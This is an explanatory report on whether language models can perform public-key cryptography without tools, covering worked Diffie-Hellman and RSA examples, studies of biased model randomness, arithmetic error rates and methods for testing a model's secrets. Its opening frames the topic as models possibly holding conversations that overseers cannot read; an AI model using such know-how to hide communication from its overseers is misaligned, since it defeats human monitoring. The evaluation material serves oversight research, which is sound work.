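# Whether language models can carry out public-key cryptography without external tools

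## What public-key cryptography asks a model to compute

Public-key cryptography is a set of methods that let two parties agree on a secret or exchange private messages, even when they have never shared a secret before and others can read everything they send. It protects most connections on the internet. Ordinary software does the work in a fraction of a second, using exact arithmetic on numbers dozens or hundreds of digits long. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text one small piece at a time, and it must do any unaided arithmetic while producing that text. If two models could carry out public-key cryptography this way, with no code, calculator or outside memory, they could hold a conversation that no one else reading it could understand, which matters to people who oversee AI systems by reading what they write.

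Two people who want to write in code must first agree on the code, and without a private channel they cannot do so secretly. For most of history, people relied on secret meetings, armed couriers and codebooks carried on ships, as Scientific American's *How two mathematicians created an equation that quietly runs the planet* recounts. These methods are impractical for large networks, since a thousand users form almost half a million pairs who might want to talk. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed that each user instead hold a matched pair of numbers, a public key that anyone may see and a private key that only its owner may know. Computing the public key from the private key is easy, but the reverse takes so much work that in practice nobody can do it.

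### One exchange with small numbers

The calculations use modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves 3. Modular exponentiation means raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder. The Diffie-Hellman exchange requires four of these operations, two on each side.

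In *Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, a lecture for computer science students at the University of Texas at Austin, Young works through an example small enough to follow by hand. The two parties, Alice and Bob, publicly agree on a modulus of 23 and a base of 5.

1. Alice chooses 6 as her secret. She computes 5⁶ = 15,625, divides by 23, and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
2. Bob chooses 15 as his secret. He computes 5¹⁵, divides by 23, and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
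3. Alice raises Bob's 19 to her own secret power, 6. The remainder is 2.
4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to his own secret power, 15. The remainder is also 2.

They now share the number 2, and neither has sent it. Their results match because both are the remainder of 5 raised to the power 6 × 15, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. Alice uses her 6 once before she hears from Bob and once after, so she has to keep it in between.

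An eavesdropper, usually called Eve, has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. With numbers this small, she can list the successive powers of 5, keeping only the remainders after division by 23: 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8. The sixth entry is Alice's public value, so Alice's secret is 6, and Eve can compute the shared secret, 2, as Alice did. She would never have needed more than 22 entries. Numbers like these make a toy key, which is small enough to work with by hand and for anyone to break at once.

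The list also shows why Eve gets stuck when the numbers are large. Ordinary powers of 5 grow steadily, so a calculator's logarithm button can recover the exponent. The remainders jump about, so Eve cannot tell from one entry whether she is close to the one she wants. Mathematicians call recovering the exponent from a remainder the discrete logarithm problem. CS 161's *Diffie-Hellman key exchange*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer security, takes a modulus of 2,048 binary digits (about 617 decimal digits) as standard. Attacks much better than writing out the list exist, but they are still far too slow at that size.

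Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, and a large enough quantum computer would solve it. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not publish their methods or say which schemes were affected. No published method lets Eve recover the secret from a full-size exchange with today's computers, which is a slightly weaker claim than most textbooks make.

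### RSA, elliptic curves and lattices

RSA is named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who published it in 1978 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. The owner of a key publishes an exponent and a modulus, which is the product of two large secret primes. A sender turns a message into a number, raises it to that exponent, divides the result by the modulus and sends the remainder. The owner recovers the message by raising the received number to a second, private exponent and again taking the remainder. An outsider could work out the private exponent only by finding the two primes.

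Elliptic-curve schemes follow the same steps as the Diffie–Hellman exchange but replace the powers of 5 with repeated additions of a point on a curve. The private key is the number of additions, and the public key is the resulting point. The numbers can be much smaller for the same security. *Elliptic Curves for Security* (Langley, Hamburg and Turner, 2016) specifies a version in which the secret starts as 32 random bytes and the public value is 32 bytes long.

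A lattice scheme hides its secret by adding small errors to a set of linear equations. The newer US encryption standard, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, is a lattice scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, introduce it as a Diffie–Hellman exchange with matrices in place of powers; it requires 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve exchange.

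### The tasks in order

Underneath the differences, all of these schemes ask for much the same work.

1. Choose a secret. Diffie and Hellman wanted every user to draw a number uniformly at random, and they expected the equipment to contain a physical source of chance such as a noisy diode. RSA asks for more, since the random numbers must also be prime. Rivest and colleagues estimated that finding one 100-digit prime would mean testing about 115 candidates.
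2. Compute the public value. In Diffie–Hellman this is one modular exponentiation, which software does by square-and-multiply, a routine that squares the running result again and again and so avoids ever writing out a number like 5¹⁵ in full.
3. Encode the message, which means turning text into a number. This hides nothing. It only puts the words into a form that arithmetic can act on, and a long message has to go in blocks.
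4. Encrypt or combine. An RSA sender raises the encoded message to the public exponent. In Diffie–Hellman each side combines the other's public value with its own secret, and the number that comes out serves as the key to an ordinary cipher, which then scrambles the message.
5. Decode. The recipient reverses the encryption, gets the number back, and turns it into text again.
6. Keep the private key private from beginning to end.

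The last task, protecting secret values, runs alongside the other five. NIST requires the owner of a private key to guard it and to destroy it when it is no longer needed. The standard applies the same rule to intermediate results, because an attacker may be able to use them to recover the key. Ordinary software can comply by erasing these results from memory, but a model that calculates by writing out its steps leaves them in its text.

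### How a language model does the work

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word, part of a word or a few digits. At three digits per token, a 617-digit number takes 206 tokens, and every one must be correct.

A language model produces each token with a forward pass, which runs the text so far through the model's layers once and ends with a probability for each possible next token. A separate routine picks one and adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, which limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, a single pass can perform. If a model is asked for the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23 and told to reply with only the number, it has to do nearly all of the calculation before the token "8" appears.

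A chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer and can read back as it goes, loosens that limit. The model might write that 5² is 25, which leaves a remainder of 2; that squaring the 2 gives 4, the remainder for 5⁴; and that 4 times 2 is 8, the remainder for 5⁶. Each pass then involves only a small calculation.

Four settings follow from this, and a result from one of them says little about the others.

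A model that answers without writing out its steps keeps the private key out of the text, as secrecy requires. But it must do all the arithmetic in the forward passes that produce the answer, and when Bob's public value, 19, arrives in a later message, it has no written record of Alice's secret number, 6.

Writing out the steps helps a model do the arithmetic, but if the steps are visible, Eve can read them too. A model that writes "my secret is 6" and then works out the remainder correctly has published its private key. A model that shows only its multiplications has also revealed the key, because anyone can read the exponent off them.

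Hidden reasoning is a chain of thought that the company running the model can read but the user or the other party does not see. The model can write the secret there without revealing it to Eve, but the company can still read it, so whether the key is private depends on whether the company counts as an eavesdropper.

With tools, the model writes a line or two of code, and ordinary software generates the random number and does the arithmetic. A correct result shows that the model can call the right program, but almost nothing about what the model itself can compute. "Unaided" means without code execution, a calculator, search, or any memory outside the model's own text, so the term covers only the other three settings.

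### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a model "can do" public-key cryptography may be asking whether it can describe the method, execute it exactly, or produce a result that is secure against someone who reads the exchange. A model can do any one of these without being able to do the next.

The strongest current models almost certainly know how public-key cryptography works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used one of the company's models to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) covers a later result from the company's testing of its models, an attack on lattice-based encryption that is purely theoretical because it would need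 a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits. Such research takes far more understanding than reciting the steps of a Diffie–Hellman exchange, but it is not evidence that a model can multiply two 600-digit numbers without a calculator.

Public-key cryptography also requires exact execution, because one wrong digit makes the whole result useless. Suppose Alice makes a mistake in the toy exchange and sends 9 instead of 8. Bob raises 9 to the power 15 and gets a remainder of 6, while Alice, working from Bob's 19, still gets 2. Nothing in either calculation shows that their keys differ, but Bob can't use his to decrypt what Alice encrypts with hers.

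Real schemes can also fail without reporting an error. According to the NIST standard, its procedure never explicitly fails as long as the inputs are well formed and the random numbers are available. Both sides always get a 256-bit value, and the two values match (with overwhelming probability) only if nothing has gone wrong. In RSA, an error tends to show up one step later. Rivest and colleagues remark that if a user mistook a composite number for a prime, the recipient would probably notice because decryption did not work.

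A fluent account of the steps that ends in a plausible number therefore doesn't show that the model succeeded. A tester can check the result by repeating the calculation in ordinary software. In Python, for example, `pow(5, 6, 23)` returns 8. If the tester doesn't know the model's secret number, they can play the other party, compute the shared number independently, and see whether a message encrypted with it decrypts correctly.

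Tests of a model should use new numbers. The exchange with 23, 5, 6 and 15 appears in lecture notes and encyclopedias, so a model that answers "2" may be recalling the answer rather than computing it. Langley and colleagues print sample inputs for their curves with the correct outputs. These samples are useful for testing software, but they are a poor test of a model that may have read the document in training.

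An exchange can be computed correctly and still be insecure. The toy exchange above contains no errors, yet Eve breaks it in six steps. A model that used a full-size modulus and made no mistakes would be no safer if it chose a secret that Eve would guess early or if it showed its working. Checking that the two parties' keys match would not detect either problem, because they would match even if Eve had the key. To test security, a tester has to give someone only the public transcript and see whether they can recover the shared number.

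Eve can only read messages. CS 161 shows that an attacker who can also alter them defeats even a full-size Diffie–Hellman exchange by substituting their own public values, so that Alice and Bob each unknowingly share a key with the attacker. Digital signatures guard against this, but they add another job to the six and have their own private keys to protect.

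## Choosing a secret number at random

Alice must first choose a private key that Eve has almost no chance of guessing, even if Eve knows exactly how Alice chose it. A full-size modulus stops Eve from listing every power, but she can still test any guess by raising the base to that number and comparing the remainder with Alice's public value. If she can narrow Alice's secret down to a million candidates, an ordinary computer can try them all within a day, however large the modulus is.

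### Entropy and min-entropy

Cryptographers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely outcomes. When some outcomes are likelier than others, two measures come apart. Shannon entropy averages over all the values a source can produce, where pᵢ is the probability of each:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Min-entropy uses only the probability of the likeliest value:

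H_min = −log₂ p_max

Shannon entropy reflects how hard it is to guess a typical output, and min-entropy how hard it is to guess the most likely one, as *On the Efficient Estimation of Min-Entropy* (2020) explains. Suppose a source gives the number 7 half the time and a perfectly random 256-bit number the other half. Its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because Eve can guess 7 and be right half the time, even though its Shannon entropy is 129 bits. NIST uses min-entropy in its standards for random number generators. A properly chosen 32-byte elliptic-curve secret has 256 bits, or very nearly that, on either measure.

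### Where a model's randomness comes from

The randomness in a model's text comes from the sampler, which picks each token according to the model's probabilities. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) points out that the sampler normally relies on a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output anyone can predict once they know its internal state. So even if a model gave every possible number the same probability, its choice would depend on a generator that belongs to whoever runs the model.

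The larger problem is that the probabilities are uneven. The sampler's draw is like a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which the model has divided into segments, one per token. If ten digits have equal segments, each draw yields 3.3 bits of randomness. If one digit takes up most of the line, most draws land on it, and less of the sampler's randomness ends up in the secret number.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 and answer directly. OLMo-3 7B Think, a small open reasoning model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, which leaves about 0.5 bits of min-entropy. The base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason, gave its most likely digit a probability of only 13.6%, which leaves 2.9 bits. Much of the skew seems to come from that later training.

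In *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) recorded token probabilities across 31,200 generations from seven models and found them far from uniform even when the prompt was empty or nonsense. This is only indirect evidence about secret numbers, because a model could give some words much higher probability than others and still give all ten digits equal probability.

### Fifty requests for a password

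In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular ran a test much closer to choosing a key. It sent several models the request "Please generate a password" 50 times each, always in a fresh conversation, at a temperature of 0.7 (a sampler setting; higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen). As with a private key, the model has to write a password that nobody else would guess.

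Claude Opus 4.6 produced passwords that looked strong, and popular strength calculators rated one of them at around 100 bits. But the 50 requests yielded only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. If that rate is typical, the most likely password has a probability of 0.36, or about 1.5 bits (−log₂ 0.36), and an attacker who tried only that password would succeed more than a third of the time.

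Irregular estimated the entropy of the same passwords at 27 bits, compared with 98 bits for a truly random 16-character string. The researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of each character position (2.08 bits for the first, where an even choice would give 6.13) and added the results. This method treats the characters as independent, but all 26 passwords that begin with G continue `7$kL9#m`, and 18 of those 26 are identical. The relevant figure for someone guessing a key is 1.5 bits.

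Passwords from a language model can be predictable even when they rarely repeat. In 50 runs, counting the first password in each reply, GPT-5.2 gave 49 different passwords and Gemini 3 Flash gave 50. Yet nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with v, and 41 of Gemini's began with K or k. Irregular could also read some of GPT-5.2's token probabilities. In one 20-character password, most characters carried less than one bit of entropy, and the fifteenth, a 2, had a probability of 99.7%. The whole password had about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random string, so an attacker would need roughly a million guesses.

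Raising the temperature did little. At temperature 0, all ten passwords were the one the model had produced most often before, and at 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, two out of ten still were. Eve could therefore start by asking the same model the same question at temperature 0 and trying its answer.

### Draws from simpler distributions

Models do badly with plain numbers as well as passwords, so the many made-up passwords that must be in their training data are probably not the only cause. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on sampling 1,000 values from each of 15 probability distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 values in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. When each value came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

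Within one response, a model can see the numbers it has already written and choose later ones to balance them. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its digits fairly balanced when it could see its earlier choices, though it tended to avoid the digits it had just used. When asked for 1,024 values at once, it sometimes repeated the same pattern every ten values. A model choosing a private key makes a single choice with no earlier ones to see, so the separate requests are the fairer comparison.

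Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 and Gemini models to pick a digit from 0 to 9, making each request separately. Every model they tested failed to pick evenly, and an even source would have had a chance below one in 10²³⁰ of producing such lopsided counts. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off answered 42 every time. The researchers also told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who knows the guard's habits should succeed 75% of the time if the guard chooses evenly, but the rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

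*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), the widest of these tests, gave 20 models 448 sampling problems and collected 100 independent answers to each. An ordinary random number generator passes every problem. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed 33%, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. Sonnet had passed 98% when only two answers counted, so its bias shows up only with repetition. A lack of general ability does not seem to explain the low scores, because Qwen3.5-2B, a tiny model by current standards, scored higher than GPT-5.4.

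Temperature mattered more here than in the password study. Nemotron's score on the text and code problems rose from about 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to about 40% at 1.2. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, but the draws still failed, and the models used the requested answer format less and less often.

A source of random numbers can fail a test of uniformity and still produce keys that are hard to guess. If every bit of a 256-bit number were slightly biased, a test with enough samples would detect the bias, but Eve still could not feasibly guess the number. The bias in these results is a problem because it is much larger, and in the case of a model that always answers 42, it leaves no entropy.

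### Generators and their seeds

A model that can run code can use a proper random number generator, but the code has to start the generator from an unpredictable value, called a seed. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python, the models typically called the standard `random.randint()` without setting a seed. The results were deterministic, apparently because the environment started from the same state on each run. Telling the models to seed from something like the current time fixed the distribution for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

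The clock is a poor seed for a key, though. If it counts in microseconds and Eve knows the hour in which Alice made her key, Eve has at most 3.6 billion seeds to try, or about 32 bits. Similar mistakes occasionally occur in ordinary use. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports 17 instances of weak random number generation in 3,032 conversations with code that draws random numbers, though many such programs have nothing to protect. Agents that call the operating system's secure generator avoid the problem.

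Models can also work through a simple generator in writing. Gu and colleagues gave models the code and a seed, and allowed no tools. Qwen3-8B got the right digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. But when a model had to choose its own seed, it chose some seeds more often than others, and the bias came back. No calculation on the seed can remove this bias, because the same seed always gives the same output. If one seed has a probability of 0.36, some output has a probability of at least 0.36.

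### Writing a random-looking string first

A model that can't pick fairly between heads and tails in one token might still collect a little randomness from each of many tokens and combine it. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompted models to write a random string and then derive their choice from it. The models often did so by adding up the characters' numeric codes and taking the remainder. For the string `K7mP9xQ2`, the codes add up to 627, which leaves no remainder when divided by 3, so a model choosing between rock, paper and scissors would take the first.

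The method works well for choices like that one. Across five models and five tasks, from a fair coin to a lopsided choice among nine words, it brought the results closer to the target in all but one case. Misaki and Akiba scored the gap with a measure that is zero for a perfect match. For DeepSeek-R1's coin tosses, the score fell from 0.036 to 0.003, close to the 0.002 of a real random number generator. The method also let a model roughly break even at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs built to exploit patterns in an opponent's moves.

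A theorem in the same paper explains why a longer string helps. Suppose the remainder from each character has a distribution 0.3 away from even, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the characters are independent, each additional character multiplies the bound on the total's bias by 0.6. For three options and 16 characters, the bound is about 0.0002.

The strings that models actually write don't meet those assumptions. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its "random" strings with the same eight characters, `K7mP9xQ2`. They also collected 1,000 strings from each of six other models, which were supposed to use all 95 printable characters evenly. All six failed the test for evenness, with Claude Opus 4.6 using only 68 of the characters and Kimi-K2.5 only 29. To reduce this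 bias, Guo and colleagues have the model write two strings and compare them character by character, recording a 1 wherever the first has the higher character code. A bias that affects both strings alike then largely cancels out, and the method did better than a single string in 24 of 25 comparisons.

Both methods are meant to produce evenly distributed output, but a key must also be secret. An experiment that Misaki and Akiba ran for another purpose separates these two properties. They had a model write strings at temperature 0, where the sampler always picks the most likely token and so adds no randomness. The strings still looked complex by standard measures, and their measured complexity rose the longer the model reasoned. But anyone with the same model, prompt and settings could in principle reproduce them exactly, so their min-entropy against such a person is zero. Eve may be able to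 run the model herself, whereas the rock-paper-scissors programs saw only past moves.

Generating a key also takes far more randomness than choosing between rock, paper and scissors, which uses 1.6 bits. A modern elliptic-curve secret needs 256. At roughly one bit per character, the rate Irregular found for GPT-5.2, the model would have to write at least 256 characters and then condense them into a single number, which takes arithmetic on numbers of about 77 digits. A long enough string from a model with a properly working sampler could contain that much entropy, but none of these studies has measured whether it does. The string also appears in the model's text, so anyone who can read it can repeat the calculation and obtain the key. Guo and colleagues explicitly warn against using their method to generate cryptographic keys, because an adversary with enough access to the system or knowledge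 of the prompt could predict the strings.

### Testing a model's secrets

An evaluator can check for weak secrets without any special access.

1. Open many fresh sessions with the prompt and settings the model would have in real use, and record the secret from each. If the model keeps its secret hidden, record the public value instead. With the same base and modulus, and no arithmetic errors, the same secret always gives the same public value.
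2. Count the repeats. A thousand sessions contain 499,500 pairs, so a source with 65,536 equally likely values (16 bits) would produce about eight matching pairs. A sound 256-bit source would produce none.
3. Estimate the min-entropy from the commonest value. NIST takes that value's observed share, p̂, and adds a margin for sampling error before taking the logarithm. With n sessions, the upper bound is p̂ + 2.576 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)).
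4. Look for shared beginnings and favourite characters, which exact repeats miss. Where the model's token probabilities are available, multiply them together to see how likely each secret was.

For Claude's passwords, p̂ is 0.36 and n is 50. The upper bound is 0.54, which lowers the min-entropy estimate from 1.5 bits to a more cautious 0.9.

Repeated sampling can show that a model's secrets are weak, but not that they are strong enough for a key. Under the same formula, the estimate is only 3.8 bits if all 50 secrets are different, as Gemini 3 Flash's passwords were. It rises to 8.1 bits after a thousand sessions without a repeat, and to about 18 after a million. Reaching 128 bits would take more than 2¹²⁸ sessions.

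## Modular exponentiation written out step by step

Once a model has a secret number, it must raise other numbers to that power and keep only the remainder after dividing by the modulus. A model that writes out its reasoning can do this with square-and-multiply, the same routine that software uses. With small numbers, the whole calculation fits on half a page and still shows most of the ways it can fail.

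### Square-and-multiply

To find the remainder of mᵉ on division by n:

1. Write e in binary, which splits it into powers of two. The exponent 7 is 111 in binary, or 4 + 2 + 1.
2. Square m, divide by n and keep the remainder. Square that remainder, divide again, and continue until there is a remainder for every power of two in e: m², m⁴, m⁸ and so on.
3. Multiply together the remainders that match the 1s in the binary exponent, dividing by n after each multiplication.

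Taking the remainder after each multiplication does not change the final result, and it keeps every intermediate number below n², which has at most twice as many digits as n. An exponent with k binary digits, w of them 1s, takes k − 1 squarings and w − 1 other multiplications.

A standard textbook example of RSA uses the primes 11 and 17, which give a modulus of 187. The public exponent is 7 and the private exponent is 23. The two exponents undo each other because 7 × 23 = 161, which is one more than 10 × 16, the product of each prime less one. To encrypt the number 88, the sender works out 88⁷:

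- 88² = 7,744, which leaves 77.
- 77² = 5,929, which leaves 132. This is the remainder for 88⁴.
- 132 × 77 = 10,164, which leaves 66, the remainder for 88⁶.
- 66 × 88 = 5,808, which leaves 11, the remainder for 88⁷.

The ciphertext is 11. The recipient decrypts it by raising 11 to the power 23, which is 16 + 4 + 2 + 1. Four successive squarings leave remainders of 121, 55, 33 and 154. Multiplying 154 by 55 leaves 55, multiplying that by 121 leaves 110, and multiplying that by the original 11 leaves 88, which is the message.

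A model may recall this example instead of computing it, as it may recall the toy exchange. If the tester changes the message to 90, the ciphertext should be 95, and a model that still writes 11 is reciting the textbook answer. New primes make a better test, partly because the textbook numbers are unusual. Since 88 is a multiple of 11, every remainder in the working is too, and the ciphertext is one of the two secret primes. The chance of such a coincidence is negligible with full-size primes.

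### One multiplication in full

The line "132 × 77 = 10,164, which leaves 66" leaves out most of the work. A model that does everything in writing needs these steps:

1. Partial products. For 132 × 7, it multiplies 2 by 7 to get 14, writes 4 and carries 1. Then 3 times 7 is 21, plus 1 is 22, so it writes 2 and carries 2. Finally 1 times 7 is 7, plus 2 is 9. The result is 924, and 132 × 70 is 9,240.
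2. Addition. 924 + 9,240 = 10,164, with more carrying.
3. A trial quotient. The model has to guess how many times 187 goes into 1,016. Six would be too many (1,122), so it tries 5, subtracts 935 and has 81 left. It brings down the final 4 to make 814 and guesses again, this time 4.
4. A last subtraction. 814 − 748 = 66. This is smaller than 187, so the division is finished.

Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, and the division by the modulus takes about as many again. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained a model to write out each of these operations. In their example, 5847 × 2, the model names a digit, multiplies it, adds the carry, compares the sum with 10 and joins the new digit to the result, which takes about nine short statements per digit. At that level of detail, multiplying two 15-digit numbers would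 take about 2,000 statements.

By default, models seem to work in bigger steps. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) compared the probabilities that two Qwen3-VL models assigned to the openings of different kinds of working. Both models gave higher probability to splitting one number into round parts (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36) than to going column by column. Splitting takes less writing, but the model has to do more arithmetic per line without showing it.

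The written lines do affect what comes after them. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three training stages of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on additions of up to six digits. He blocked the model's access to individual lines of its own working and measured how much its later predictions changed. At the two later stages, blocking lines about carries changed the predictions more than blocking random lines. Written working raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount only at the last stage, where the gain was 6.2 percentage points.

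### Where the errors come from

Models can get even one small step wrong. In 2025, some gave the wrong remainder for 44² divided by 187 (the correct remainder is 66). Longer calculations have more chances to fail. Balter and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which each digit operation fails independently with probability p. A calculation with N operations is then correct with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.

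Real models can do worse than that. Ben Slama and Armetta fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, on the separate sub-steps and then on whole multiplications of a four- to six-digit number by a single digit. Before the last round of training, the model got each kind of sub-step right at least 99% of the time. If errors at those rates were independent, roughly 90% of the products would be correct, but the finished model got only 42.1% right. Either the last round weakened the earlier skills or the model has trouble combining the steps.

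Language models often make mistakes in carrying and lining up digits. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading 2025 models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In one, the model carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10, and these slips looked largely random and independent of each other. In the other, the model shifted one of the numbers sideways before adding.

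The shifts probably come from the way models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a long number into groups of three from the left and leaves any leftover digits at the end. Without commas, the two partial products in the example above would become "924" and "924" followed by "0". The token "924" is worth ten times as much in the second number, and a model that treats the two as equal might add 924 to 924 and get 1,848. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly shifted numbers by three places, while Gemini models, which process numbers one digit at a time, mostly shifted them by one. Commas can help because they make the groups line up from the right. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work in which such separators made GPT-4 more accurate.

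Models can also make mistakes when adding up the partial products. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B was asked for 62 × 79 and correctly wrote 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After further training, it got the same problem right.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a much longer chain by having the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an old method for turning a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The calculation has 64 rounds, and four numbers of up to ten digits pass from each round to the next. When a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, its typical mistake was to find the right sum but subtract the wrong multiple of the modulus, though it often detected this by comparing sizes.

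Copying caused more trouble than arithmetic. In another version of the experiment, exact tools did every calculation and the model only had to pass the numbers along through 196 steps. It produced the correct fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on the better of two hosting services. The most common new error was putting the four numbers back in the wrong order. Square-and-multiply gives a model less to keep track of (a running square, a running product and its place in the exponent), but with a full-size modulus each of those numbers is hundreds of digits long.

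Models sometimes never finish a calculation. Another 71 of Pai and Xian's runs on that service produced no fingerprint, although some were abandoned development runs. Dalton found that the fully trained Olmo model often failed to stop when adding six-digit numbers, sometimes even with a very large token allowance. A tester can see this kind of failure at once, but can't spot a wrong digit just by looking.

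### Measured accuracy and token cost

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest measurements of how well reasoning models do arithmetic without a calculator. Each model received 500 problems of each type, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per problem.

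| Model, with extended reasoning | Multiplication | Division | Powers and roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% (8,749) | 91.4% (16,165) | 46.8% (28,086) |
| GPT OSS 120B | 87.2% (1,820) | 45.4% (3,133) | 13.4% (2,815) |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% (5,789) | 47.0% (8,161) | 10.4% (9,889) |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63.6% (6,921) | 54.0% (9,079) | 10.6% (9,459) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% (11,901) | 48.0% (11,462) | 8.2% (8,748) |
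| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% (13,698) | 31.6% (15,390) | 5.6% (20,149) |

Kreitner and colleagues conclude that a single hard calculation takes between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens. GPT OSS 120B was an exception, using only 1,820 tokens per multiplication and still coming second. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more than six times as many and got fewer than half of its products right, so the length of a chain of thought does not show whether it is correct. Written reasoning clearly matters, though. With its reasoning set to minimal, GPT-5 got only 14.2% of the products right, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that leading models cannot do five-digit multiplication without writing out steps.

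These figures apply to cryptography only with caveats. The column for powers and roots is the least relevant because it covers ordinary powers, with answers rounded to 15 digits. Numbers never grow that large in square-and-multiply, so the multiplication and division scores are a better guide. Even for those operations, the scoring checked only the first 15 significant digits, so a longer product with a wrong final digit could count as correct. In modular arithmetic, the final digit matters as much as the first. Kreitner and colleagues also could not rule out that the commercial models used hidden tools, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

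One modular multiplication needs both a product and a division. For numbers of this size, that would take about 25,000 tokens at GPT-5's rates and about 5,000 at GPT OSS 120B's. Errors also compound across multiplications. A random 20-bit exponent takes about 29 multiplications, and a full-size key takes thousands. If each multiplication is right 97.8% of the time, all 29 will be right only 52% of the time, not counting mistakes in division.

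Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication problems of one to ten digits, in base 10 and base 7. Each model had 32 independent attempts at each problem, with up to 10,240 tokens per attempt. In base 10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once. Base 7 multiplication was much harder, and accuracy could drop suddenly as digits were added. DeepSeek-R1-7B failed all 32 attempts on 6% of the three-digit problems and on 74% of the four-digit ones. The 14B version solved 14% of the six-digit problems on the first attempt and 84% within 32. The 1.5B version never solved a problem with seven or more digits.

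Base 10 addition took 2,702 tokens on average, and base 7 multiplication took 7,391. Multiplying very small numbers can take far fewer, since GPT-OSS-120B needed only 116 to 153 tokens for one- and two-digit multiplication in base 10. A model that gets the right answer once in 32 attempts can use that answer only if it can tell which attempt was right.

GPT-5, whose results appear in the table, dates from August 2025, and none of these studies measures written multiplication in a model released since mid-2026. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked the newer GPT-5.5 and six open models to square numbers of 4 to 40 digits without a tool. But they limited each response to 512 tokens, about a seventeenth of what GPT-5 used on a typical product in the table, so a wrong answer might only mean that the model reached the limit before finishing. Today's best models are probably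 more accurate than the table suggests, but measuring the difference would require a new test.

### Checks a model can write for itself

Casting out nines is a quick check on a multiplication. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder on division by 9. The digits of 132 add up to 6, and those of 77 add up to 14, which leaves 5. Since 6 × 5 = 30 leaves 3, the product must also leave 3. The answer 10,164 passes because its digits add up to 12, which leaves 3. Qwen3-8B's wrong answer of 4,858 for 62 × 79 fails because it leaves 7 instead of 2.

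The check misses any error that is a multiple of 9, such as two swapped digits (10,146 for 10,164) or a 9 in place of a 0. It lets through about one in nine random errors. It also misses the sideways shifts that Bie and colleagues found so often, because multiplying a number by 10 does not change its remainder on division by 9. The mistaken sum 924 + 924 = 1,848 leaves the expected remainder of 3, so it passes.

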